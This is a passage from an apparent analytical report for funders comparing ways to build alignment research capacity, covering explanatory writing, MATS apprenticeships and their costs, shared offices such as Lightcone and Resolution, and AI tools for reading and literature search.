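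Money could have fixed some of this. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of editing per article costs $5,000. But money would not have removed the conflict between coaching authors and judging them, so a funder who wants to try again should probably give those jobs to different people.

MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, announced a more modest effort, a journal for mainly theoretical alignment research that will pay its reviewers. One reviewer of each accepted paper will also write a short guide to who should read it and what its weaknesses are. The more detailed plan in *An Alignment Journal* describes a trial at a 2025 conference, where reviewing cost about $850 a paper, including $100 for the guide. The journal expects to spend about $3,000 a paper, and estimates that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. When *The Alignment Journal* was published,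 the editors were inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The guides should help people decide what to read, but they won't make difficult papers easier to understand.

### The Wikipedia experiment

The best causal evidence that accessible writing changes research comes from chemistry. In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) had PhD students write 43 articles, for $100 each, on graduate-level topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. They uploaded a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest. They then compared the wording of all 43 with papers in 50 chemistry journals, before and after the upload. If chemists were using the new articles, the wording of later papers should have moved closer to the uploaded articles than to the ones held back.

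They did, by 0.12 percentage points on a measure of textual similarity, a bit more than three times the standard error. Thompson and Hanley translate this as about one in every 830 meaningful words, or four or five words in an average paper. That is tiny for any one paper, but it is an average over thousands, most of which had little to do with the topic.

The effect appeared in introductions, results and conclusions. In methods sections, the estimate was about half as large and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So there is no good evidence that the articles changed which experiments people ran. However, the study covered only the period three to nine months after the upload, when most chemists would already have planned their experiments. Papers cited in the uploaded articles received about 21% more citations than papers cited in the articles that were not uploaded, but this could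 easily be chance.

Thompson and Hanley estimate that Wikipedia spreads science about 2,000 times more cheaply than conventional methods. They get this figure by dividing costs by the number of words changed in introductions, which is an odd measure of scientific progress. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone understood the chemistry faster, and the transmission view depends on that.

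The experiment also included 45 articles on econometrics, but these got less than a thirtieth as many views per article as the chemistry ones, too few for the study to detect an effect. Alignment theory's audience is probably more like that of econometrics than chemistry, so a funder shouldn't expect the chemistry result to carry over.

### How explanatory writing fails

A fluent text can convince readers that they understand something they can't use. Surveys won't detect this, because satisfied readers give good ratings. The problem becomes clear when readers try an exercise, or try to extend the result, and can't start. One commenter, who included some of their own pieces in the criticism, said that most alignment distillations were useful exercises for the writer but completely useless for most other people.

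Some good explanations are wasted because the work they explain isn't useful for further research. Readers can do the exercises, but a year later none of them has built on the result. Page views look healthy whether or not readers build on the work, so a funder has to ask for examples of use. Better still, the funder can ask who will use the piece, and for what, before paying for it.

Weak career rewards affect how long people keep doing explanatory work. Wentworth believes that Xu took up distilling in order to do technical research later, and expects this path to be common. The plan is sensible for the individual, but people may leave just as they get good at explaining. A programme can check how many of its writers are still writing explanations after two years, and whether anyone has updated the work of those who stopped.

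### Explaining problems that nobody has solved

People who hold the intelligence view argue that the hardest problems have no solutions to explain, and that explaining failed attempts well doesn't produce one.

The complaint is correct but incomplete. As one of the replies to Soares noted, newcomers to an unsolved problem can at least catch up faster if earlier researchers wrote up what they tried. Olah and Carter also argue that when people can't explain an idea well, they often don't understand it as well as they could. Explaining an argument may reveal a mistake in it, and Wentworth expects adjunct distillers to speed up research directly by supplying examples and intuitions. These replies support having a capable explainer work alongside the people on an open problem much more than they support producing more tutorials.

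Faster reading alone barely helps when the next result is decades away. An explanation that also stops several people from repeating the same failure could be worth far more, because it shortens the search for that result.

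## Mentorship and research apprenticeships

Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully write down and that others learn by working alongside them. In research, it includes a feel for when a surprising result is really a bug, and research taste, which is judgement about which questions, definitions and experiments are worth pursuing. If newcomers to alignment mostly lack this kind of knowledge, more tutorials won't help them much, and a funder should pay for time with people who have it.

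### The laser nobody could build from a paper

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic study of tacit knowledge, followed laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. Collins later interviewed the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on.

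Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one working, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. One group built what it thought was an exact copy, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

Some of this was ordinary secrecy. British universities saw each other as competitors, so their scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. But the builders often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such machining impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister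 rail, and both versions worked well.

A funder can reduce secrecy by paying people to publish more detail. Collins mentions one later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but a laboratory that set out to follow it still began by phoning the authors. It is harder to get builders to publish details they don't realize are important. Collins later added that nobody got the laser to work when their informant was a middleman who had never built one. If alignment is similar, a distiller who has never done the research can't replace a mentor who has.

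In 1999, scientists in the West first managed to repeat measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses, about 20 years after Russian scientists had made them. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

It isn't clear how far this applies to alignment. Much of the empirical work is software, and researchers can share the exact code, so repeating an experiment should be much easier than copying a laser. People probably still have to learn from each other how to choose the next experiment. Collins believed that theoretical work also depends on tacit knowledge, but admitted that he didn't know how to study it directly.

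### How an apprenticeship runs

MATS, the fellowship that Kidd helps run in Berkeley and London, is the largest in the field. Applicants first submit short written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research then take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill, and the coding test takes three to five hours. Those who pass apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors interview applicants or set them trial tasks, then rank the ones they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching process combines the two sets of rankings.

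MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned evaluation that appears to be internal, reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of those 189, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

Fellows spend the early weeks agreeing on a project with their mentor. After that, most work independently and meet the mentor, typically once a week. According to the MATS (2026) guide for applicants, each fellow also has a research manager, who comments on plans, helps with stalled projects and gives career advice. Fellows usually write a research plan partway through and present a poster at the end. They share an office, meals and housing, so they also learn from one another.

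About three quarters of MATS fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. To do so, they need their mentor's endorsement and a good assessment of their earlier work from reviewers who don't know whose it is. Most of the apprenticeship happens in this extension, which accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

In autumn 2026, MATS ran a ten-week programme that paid each fellow $5,000 a month and provided $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. This was its first autumn cohort, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year instead of two. For the 12-week cohort that starts in January 2027, it is offering $6,400 a month, with up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical subjects.

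MATS has 631 alumni, and says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. About 10% have co-founded a safety start-up. The employment figure was about 80% when MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, but the two figures cover different groups of alumni.

### What a fellow costs

When raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. In summer 2026, the stipend and computing budget accounted for $27,000 of that. For winter 2027, they total at least $43,200 if fellows use their whole computing budget, so Kidd's figure is now too low.

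The average cost per fellow is higher than the cost of adding one more, because it includes staff, offices and extensions. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, most of it from Coefficient Giving. With 100 fellows twice a year, that is about $105,000 per fellow. This estimate is crude because donations aren't the same as spending, and some of the money may have been for 2026. But another calculation gives a similar answer. The extension now pays $7,680 a month, so if three quarters of fellows stay for 6 to 12 months, extension stipends add an average of $35,000 to $69,000 per fellow. Adding that to Kidd's figure, which seems to cover only the initial programme, gives roughly $75,000 to $110,000.

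If a fellow costs $105,000 and 75% remain in the field, the cost per researcher who stays is about $140,000. This figure probably leaves out most of the mentors' time, since many of them work for AI companies and other organisations.

The average may also hide large differences in fellows' impact. After the summer 2023 programme, MATS commented that the top one to five fellows were plausibly responsible for most of the impact. A cohort of 120 costs about $12.6 million at this rate, so if five fellows account for nearly all of its value, a funder pays about $2.5 million for each of them.

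Other programmes are much cheaper. AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that work on a project part-time and online. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, and Holton, its author, put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. The $140,000 figure for MATS isn't directly comparable because it counts everyone still in the field, whether or not they are there because of MATS. Some people also attend the camp and later MATS, so both programmes can count the same researcher as a success.

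ARENA is closer to a course than an apprenticeship. It teaches the engineering side of alignment research in four to five weeks. The program covers travel and accommodation but pays no stipend. Of 33 participants in one cohort, four moved straight into safety jobs and 24 more were actively looking for them.

### Why mentor hours limit growth

Kidd argued in 2023 that courses like ARENA could run at scale and be copied elsewhere because the machine-learning tutors they need are plentiful. Apprenticeships instead need mentors who already do good alignment research.

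Suppose each fellow needs two hours of a mentor's time each week, one for a meeting and one for reading drafts. A cohort of 120 then needs 240 hours a week, the equivalent of six senior researchers working full time. If a typical mentor can spare four hours a week, the cohort needs 60 mentors. A cohort of 1,200 would need 600, which may be more than the number of people who do any direct alignment work.

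For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors wanted a total of 223 MATS fellows, but the program had room for about 80. Twelve advisers rated the mentors, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, plus some who scored between 5 and 7. With more money, MATS could have taken more fellows that winter, but some of them would have had lower-rated mentors.

The supply of mentors can also grow only as fast as fellows become good enough to supervise others. For example, a programme with 100 mentors and 300 fellows a year would eventually gain 15 mentors a year, before anyone leaves, if 5% of fellows were ready to mentor after three years. If 20% were ready, it would gain 60. A funder should ask for the real percentage, because it affects long-run growth much more than the stipend does. Applications can grow far faster than the number of mentors. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort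 validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* shows them rising from 878 to 2,210 in about 18 months.

Mentoring also takes time away from research. One inventor of the TEA laser told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted the development programme for a year. The British laboratory that helped everyone else became harder to reach as enquiries increased. If the intelligence view is right that only a handful of people can make progress on the hardest problems, a funder should be careful about asking them to teach. Mentors who do more ordinary empirical work are easier to replace, so the field loses less research when they teach.

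### What happens when mentors and colleagues disappear

Able students tend to seek out good mentors, so their success doesn't prove that the mentors helped. Economists have got around this by studying scientists who lost a colleague or teacher for reasons unrelated to their own work.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5–8% on average and didn't recover. The decline seemed to depend more on how similar a collaborator's research was to the scientist's than on how physically close the two worked.

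Fabian Waldinger used the Nazi government's dismissal of professors in the 1930s to study how the quality of a department's staff affects its students and researchers. *Quality Matters* (2010) compared mathematics PhD students whose departments lost some of their best staff with those whose departments lost none. An increase of one standard deviation in staff quality raised a student's chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. But *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no evidence that established physicists, chemists and mathematicians became less productive when they lost excellent colleagues from their own department.

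Azoulay and colleagues found that scientists suffer when they lose a star co-author, while Waldinger's second study found no such harm from losing a star in the same department. Both could be right, because most people in a department never write a paper together, and someone who loses a co-author loses ideas and skills they were using. Waldinger's result for students is the most relevant to a fellowship, and it supports paying for good mentors. However, those students had years with their professors rather than ten weeks, and the study measured the quality of the whole department, not of each student's supervisor.

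A strong mentor can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, outsiders published more in the star's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. MATS lets mentors choose fellows for their own agendas, so it could have this problem too. But there is some support for Kidd's hope that newcomers will go on to criticise their mentors. MATS fellows have published useful criticism of several mentors' agendas, including Wentworth's work on abstraction.

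### Teaching or selection

A programme that accepts one applicant in 17 would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. Nobody has measured how many fellows would have entered the field without MATS, so the percentages here are invented. If 75% of fellows stay in the field but 50% would have been there anyway, MATS added only 25% of them, and each additional researcher cost about $420,000. Crediting MATS with the full 75% would put the cost at $140,000. If 65% would have been there anyway, the cost is just over $1 million.

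The closest thing to evidence is weak. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used application data to predict how mentors later rated the fellows. The data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts. These figures don't show that what happens during the programme matters more than who gets in, because everyone in the sample had already passed the selection and so differed much less than the applicants did. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball players are best. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues also found that application data didn't predict the later careers of people who trained as both doctors and scientists, but their result has the same limitation.

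Alumni value MATS for credentials and connections as well as skills. In a MATS survey with 123 replies, 32 people credited the program with improving their research or technical skill. A stronger CV got 30 mentions, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21, for a combined 75. But the field gains little if a better CV or reference only helps one person get a job that another able person would otherwise have taken. The survey was voluntary, and people who did well are more likely to reply.

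Selection can easily look like training in publication records. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of 42 fellows whose last cohort was summer 2024 had published since. In the group that appears to have gone on to the extension, 31 of 33 had. The extra months probably helped, but MATS had also chosen those people because their early work was good.

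A better comparison would use similar people who didn't attend. *A matched cohort examination of publication rates among clinical subspecialty fellows* (Ehlers, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) compared doctors who took a research training programme with matched peers who didn't, and measured how soon each group reached a fifteenth publication. Matching is better than nothing, but it can't account for things nobody recorded, such as how much someone wanted a research career.

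MATS could measure its effect better by comparing participants with people on its waiting list. The 63 people on the summer 2026 list were nearly good enough to get in, since mentors had ranked all of them. Better still, MATS could draw lots for the last places. This would probably weaken selection very little, because its own evaluation describes fine ranking among the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork". With 60 people admitted by lot and 60 turned away, the estimated effect on the share still in the field would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Three such cohorts would cut that to about 10. The programme should check on both groups after two or three years and have someone judge their work without knowing who attended. Many of the people turned away will join other fellowships, so the result would show what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which funders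 need to know when choosing between programmes.

### Short programmes and quick results

A fellow who has ten weeks, and then needs a good review to continue, has a reason to pick a project that will work in that time. This is one way Wentworth's newcomers could end up on easy problems. The job market adds to this pressure. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of fellows told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment.

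There is little direct evidence that the format changes what people work on. Most fellows stay for the extension, so they have nine months or more. MATS also doesn't seem to turn theorists away. In summer 2026, it made offers to 5.2% of applicants who ticked the theory track and 6.4% of those who ticked the empirical one, though many ticked both. But fellows have to choose a project before they know whether they will get the extension.

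The work fellows produce during the programme also predicts little about what they will do later. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared three cohorts' research plan grades with the fellows' later publications and found almost no correlation. Publications are a poor measure of slow, difficult work, but the result is still a reason not to judge a project too harshly on an early plan.

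MATS has launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year, saying that foundational problems often need years of concentrated effort. The residency is for researchers who already have a substantial body of work, so it doesn't help beginners who want to start on such problems. To help beginners, a funder could guarantee a few fellows their extension funding at admission, then see whether they choose harder problems than the rest of the cohort.

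## Offices, residencies and large teams in one place

People who share a building can ask each other short questions as they come up, so they ask more of them than a fellow who saves questions for a weekly meeting with a mentor. They also meet people they would not have thought to email, and a colleague at lunch may point out a mistaken assumption before anyone has worked from it for a month.

The economist Robert Solow expected to make a career in statistics and probability models. He then got an office near Paul Samuelson's, talked to him regularly, and drifted into mainstream economics, where both later won Nobel prizes. But few people have an office near someone of Samuelson's ability, and people who want to work together often arrange to sit together, so it is hard to tell how much the office itself adds.

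### The asbestos moves in Paris

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied a case where people had little choice about their neighbours. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its dangers, and the Jussieu campus in Paris was full of it. Between 1997 and 2014, an outside agency moved the campus's laboratories around in five waves, often at short notice. Catalini used 39,527 publications to compare pairs of laboratories before and after a move put them in the same building.

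Moving into the same building made a pair of laboratories 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. But only 0.4% of pairs collaborated in a given year, and sharing a building added only about 1.5 percentage points, so a campus would have to bring together nearly 70 pairs to get one more collaborating pair a year. Most of the gain came from laboratories that had worked on different topics and cited different papers, so they probably knew little about each other. Their joint papers took two years or more to appear.

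The moves also separated some neighbours. These pairs didn't collaborate significantly less afterwards, although the estimates are noisy. Catalini concludes that the main obstacle is finding a suitable partner, and that people who have found one can keep working together at a distance. But distance seems to affect how good the work is. Pairs in the same building were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the top quarter for citations, and separated pairs became less likely to do so.

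If most of the benefit comes from introductions, a funder may not need an office to get it. Catalini cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues put randomly chosen scientists from one university in a room together for 90 minutes. This made them 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. A residency of a few months is a compromise between a short meeting and a permanent office, since people can meet, start a project and then go home.

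### Remote teams and new ideas

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, studied 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They count a paper as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the papers it built on. Among teams in a single city, 28% of papers were disruptive, compared with 22% when the members were more than 600 km apart. But distant teams also differ from local ones in size, field and experience. When Lin and colleagues allowed for these differences and compared each author's papers with one another, the gap shrank to 20.4% against 19.5%. They treat two universities in the same city as one place, so they can't measure what sharing a building adds.

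Their evidence on who does what is more useful for alignment. They collected statements of each author's contribution from 89,575 papers in four journals. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when their team was in one city and 51% when it was remote. In single-city teams, a large gap in eminence barely changed the chance that two co-authors had conceived the work together. In remote teams, that chance fell from 33% for equals to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Some of the single-city pairs were probably students and their supervisors. Even so, a remote newcomer seems more likely to run experiments that somebody else thought of, which is a poor way to learn research taste.

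Carl Benedikt Frey also worked on a study, described in VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, that reached a different conclusion about recent years. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) followed teams that started in one place and then split up. Over 60 years, splitting up cut a team's chance of disruptive work by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 10%. But after 2010, teams that had split did better. Improved software for remote work may explain this, by letting a team benefit from what each member learns from local colleagues. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found remote teams at a disadvantage in every period. Neither study assigned teams at random, and a scientist who moves away has often found a better job.

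The pandemic doesn't settle the matter. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, found that co-authors of preprints have worked much further apart since 2021, and that preprints have received fewer citations in their first year since 2020. Too much else changed at the same time for this to be good evidence against remote work. (The study's own authors were an average of 3,475 km apart.)

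A shared office therefore probably helps newcomers and people who don't yet know each other's work the most. Established researchers with good collaborators elsewhere may gain little from it, and Waldinger found no drop in their output when excellent colleagues left the department.

### Alignment's shared offices

Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021. The office cost about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time. Staff time added roughly $75,000 a year, bringing the total to about $1.4 million a year. About 100 people had more or less permanent access, so the office cost around $14,000 a year per person. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, the office has to make them about 9% more productive to pay for itself.

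Lightcone closed the office in March 2023, mainly because Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation, had come to doubt that the wider alignment and effective altruism community was doing good. His doubts grew after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the community's major donors. An office that helps people work faster is harmful if they are doing the wrong work. But that is an objection to the tenants' work, and it doesn't show that shared offices fail to spread ideas.

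A complaint from Habryka's colleague Ben Pace bears more directly on the transmission view. He thought few new projects had come out of the office, except among people who already had a long history together. This looks like the opposite of Catalini's result, but the office was only about 18 months old, and the Paris laboratories took longer than that to publish together. Before the closure, Pace also interviewed the leaders of three resident organisations and 13 other users, and learned of several benefits the staff hadn't noticed.

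Lightcone's later venue, Lighthaven, is a campus of seven buildings in Berkeley that mostly hosts events and programmes and usually charges for them. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* gives a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day. At that rate, a three-day meeting for 50 people costs $15,000 to $37,500 before travel, about what the old office cost to run for four to ten days. The meeting seems better value for a funder who mainly wants to introduce people to each other.

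FAR.AI, a research nonprofit formerly based in the Lightcone office, now has its own coworking space in Berkeley. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the space as a hub for the field but doesn't report how many people use it or what they have done together. The closest equivalent in London is the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that has housed ARENA courses, MATS fellows and small research organisations.

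### Resolution

The largest test of working in one place is Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 as Sequent. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many in Berkeley and others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

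Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution's founders want stronger grounds for confidence in it than experiments on current models can provide. They don't know which line of research will provide those grounds, so they plan to pursue several, hoping that partial success in one will fill a gap in another. For example, one way to supervise a very capable AI is to have two models debate while a judge picks the winner. Game theory might show that honest debate is a stable outcome, but this helps only if training leads the models there, and learning theory might show whether it does.

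The case for doing all this in one organisation is partly about time. Resolution argues that if groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will get very few cycles. Suppose there are three years left, and a group needs four months to test each idea before passing on what it learned. With six months between exchanges, each cycle takes ten months and there is time for three. If people talk every week, there is time for eight. Talking every day would hardly improve on that, because each test would still take four months.

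This is a good argument for frequent contact, but it doesn't show that everyone has to be in the same building. The institute's team and Timaeus were already working together as separate organisations, and that experience is one of the reasons they joined forces. It also makes the two-year delay in Paris less worrying for Resolution, since some of its staff have already worked together.

Resolution is organised into divisions to keep the advantages of small teams. A handful of research directors report to Irving, and each controls their own area's research, culture and hiring. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a few people can be enough for an area. One division has five named members, who work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of minds and decision-making. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says that the team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its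 research, and that joining doesn't mean endorsing everything else at Resolution. Gillen considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority than most technical safety work, including the team's own.

The divisions can also share things that small groups struggle to afford, such as strong security. AI companies may refuse to give outsiders their newest models without it, and one large organisation has to pay for it only once.

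Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution doesn't fit neatly under either view. Resolution is only partly a bet on transmission. It expects most of its impact to come from automating research with AI, and it is recruiting experienced researchers and exceptional mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. If it succeeds, it will be hard to say how much having people in one place contributed.

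### What it costs to bring people together

People who talk every day may start to think alike. In Paris, laboratories that shared a building gradually cited more of the same papers, while separated ones cited fewer. Many alignment researchers told Habryka that they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley, though Habryka wasn't sure their work had improved. Thinking alike could hurt the field because nobody knows which approach will work. If daily contact reduced ten independent approaches to five, and each had a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would fall from about 40% to 23%.

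Resolution thinks that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and admits that its own research could do the same. Autonomous divisions should help if their directors can disagree with Irving without losing resources. Irving also told 80,000 Hours that when executives lurk in junior researchers' online discussions, the conversation moves to private messages. The same could easily happen in an office where the boss always sits nearby.

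Location also determines who can take part. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the study of remote teams, told Katherine Wright of *Physics Magazine* that young researchers need more open immigration policies so that they can work together in person. A researcher who can't get an American visa can't work from an office in Berkeley. Resolution's remote posts help, but remote staff miss whatever the building adds. A funder could pay for a second office in another country, but Pace found it hard to run two sites, and thought that managing a space well required being there for at least a fifth of each week, and ideally half.

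A large team takes researchers from other groups, and that loss is harder to see in a budget than rent. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers who could help found new organisations are already scarce, and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. If 30 of its staff came from a field of 300, other groups would lose a tenth of their people. Some of those 30 would also have been mentors. If 15 of them stopped supervising two fellows each, programmes like MATS would have to find new mentors for 30 fellows.

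Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and says this could reduce opportunities for them. It hopes to compensate by publishing openly, sharing tools and passing some of its grant to other groups. The agent foundations team plans to take interns and junior researchers later, so this may change.

### How a funder could tell whether an office works

Lightcone counted how many people used a keycard each week. This shows whether people like coming to an office, perhaps partly for amenities such as lunch, but not whether they learn from each other. Charging for desks gives better information, because people who pay must value the space.

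A funder should look for collaborations between people who had never worked together before they arrived. It could also ask the office's users every few months when a conversation there last led them to change or drop a project, and confirm each account with the other person involved. If nobody can give an example after a year, the office is probably pleasant to work in but has little effect on which projects people pursue.

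The manager could also assign rooms by lot and see whether roommates help each other more than other people in the building do. Joint papers would be too rare to show a difference. Sixty people in ten rooms of six make 150 pairs of roommates, and if the increase were the same as in Paris, only about two more of those pairs would collaborate each year. Comments on drafts, shared code and changes to experiments are more common, so they would show a difference sooner. Assigning rooms by lot can't show whether the office is better than no office, but if more people apply than there are desks, the manager can assign desks by lot too and compare the people who get one with those who don't.

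For Resolution, the most direct check is how often and how soon its divisions use each other's results. If they rarely do, the funder is paying for several small groups that share a building. The funder should also ask where each senior researcher came from and what happened to the work they left. If promising projects elsewhere stopped when their leaders moved to Berkeley, the funder should count the loss of those projects as a drawback of bringing the researchers together.

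## Tools for thought and AI systems that explain existing work

A good tool for thought can take years to build, but giving it to one more person costs little. A researcher who can't get a visa to work in Berkeley can still use the same software as the people who work there.

The best-known attempt to build tools for thought began with Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer. *Historic Firsts* traces his programme from a 1951 idea of people exploring a vast store of information on screens to a public demonstration in 1968. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out his aim of making people better at approaching a complex problem, understanding as much of it as they need, and solving it. The demonstration included a mouse, linked documents and shared editing. These are all ordinary now, but when someone asked Engelbart in 2006 how much of his vision had come true, he joked that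 about 2.8% had.

### Quantum Country

Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) repeat that joke in *How Can We Develop Transformative Tools for Thought?*, which argues that computers have changed human thinking much less than writing did. Their own attempt is Quantum Country, an online introduction to quantum computing. Its first essay has 112 short questions, which readers answer as they read and again later when the site emails them. The site uses spaced repetition, so each correct answer lengthens the gap before the next review, from five days to two weeks, then a month, and eventually four months. A wrong answer shortens it by one step. After six rounds, most readers had shown they could remember an answer for about 54 days on average. The reviews took about 95 minutes in total, on top of four hours of reading.

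People who come back six times are unusually keen, so Matuschak and Nielsen also ran a small experiment. They withheld reviews of eight questions from 25 readers for two weeks, and those readers' accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, a drop within the margin of error. Among 16 readers who reviewed as usual, accuracy rose from 89% to 96%.

A later comparison, Matuschak's *In-essay Quantum Country prompts boost performance on first repetition*, shows a larger effect of practice on how well readers remembered answers after a month. On the two hardest questions, readers who hadn't practised were right 42% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who had. On the easiest question, the figures were 89% and 91%. Practice seems to help most with hard material, though the two groups came from different experiments, so other differences may have contributed.

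Matuschak's *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory* rates the evidence as of 2023. The evidence is strong that people who do the reviews remember what they read, weaker that they would have forgotten much more without the reviews, and absent for other subjects. Matuschak's *The mnemonic medium works well for linear primers in established fields* suggests one reason to expect trouble in alignment. In an unsettled field, readers are more likely to doubt the author's choice of what is worth remembering. The format would probably work better for the mathematics newcomers need than for the competing theories they read later.

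### Why these tools are hard to fund and measure

Matuschak and Nielsen partly blame the shortage of tools for thought on how easy they are to copy. Adobe spent heavily on design software, and then Sketch and Figma took some of its customers without doing as much research. Video games are also copied, but they often earn most of their money in the first few months, which a tool that takes years to master can't do. The work also lacks a clear final goal, which makes it hard for a company to set targets. Matuschak crowdfunds his own research.

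A philanthropist doesn't need to earn the money back, so a useful tool that anyone can copy is a good candidate for a grant. It is harder to find out whether the tool helped. In *Towards impact through intimacy in my memory system research*, Matuschak (2022) says he had run many tests of recall but knew little about whether readers understood the subject more deeply or could use it. He tried several times to find out in university courses, but few students took part seriously. His *What’s the big-picture impact of the mnemonic medium on readers?* collects comments from readers, who mention better conversations and easier classes later on. One had tried designing a quantum circuit that adds numbers. But most had read the essays out of curiosity and had no work that depended on them. Fellows in an alignment programme would make better test readers, because they need the material for a project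 within weeks.

In 2019, Matuschak and Nielsen believed tools for thought might matter more over the next few decades than work on artificial general intelligence. AI has advanced quickly since then, and researchers now use it for some of the jobs Engelbart had in mind.

### Finding earlier work under another name

A keyword search works only if the searcher can guess the author's words. Alignment researchers often invent their own terms, so they can easily miss work on the same idea.

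The clearest evidence that AI can help comes from mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Some are marked as open only because nobody has noticed the solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 to search for solutions to all of the nearly 700 open problems. It found published solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten more. One solution was in a 1984 paper that didn't mention Erdős or the problem, because it proved something more general in different vocabulary. Another was a brief side comment that relied on an earlier paper in German.

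Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, but they couldn't know how many solutions GPT-5 had missed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports some misses of this kind. The team ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 problems marked as open, and it gave meaningfully correct answers to 13. Nine of those already had published solutions. The agent found five of the nine in the literature, but it wrote its own proofs for the other four, and people discovered the earlier solutions afterwards. Checking for earlier work was the slowest part of the project.

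Medical researchers have better figures on how many relevant studies AI search tools miss, because a systematic review is supposed to find them all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises 18 evaluations of these tools, up to October 2025. The median tool found 17% of the relevant studies, with a range of 0% to 97%. Of the results the median tool returned, 7% were relevant.

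Elicit, an AI research assistant that began at the nonprofit Ought and is now a company, has performed very differently in different tests. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* tested it on four reviews. Elicit found 38% of the included studies, while the original searches had found 94%. But 40% of what Elicit returned was relevant, compared with 8% for the original searches, and it found some studies that those searches had missed. In May 2026, Pradyumna Prasad's *Evaluating Elicit’s Systematic Literature Review Capabilities* reported that Elicit found 95% of the studies across 994 medical reviews. The product may have improved a great deal, but the second test comes from the company that sells it.

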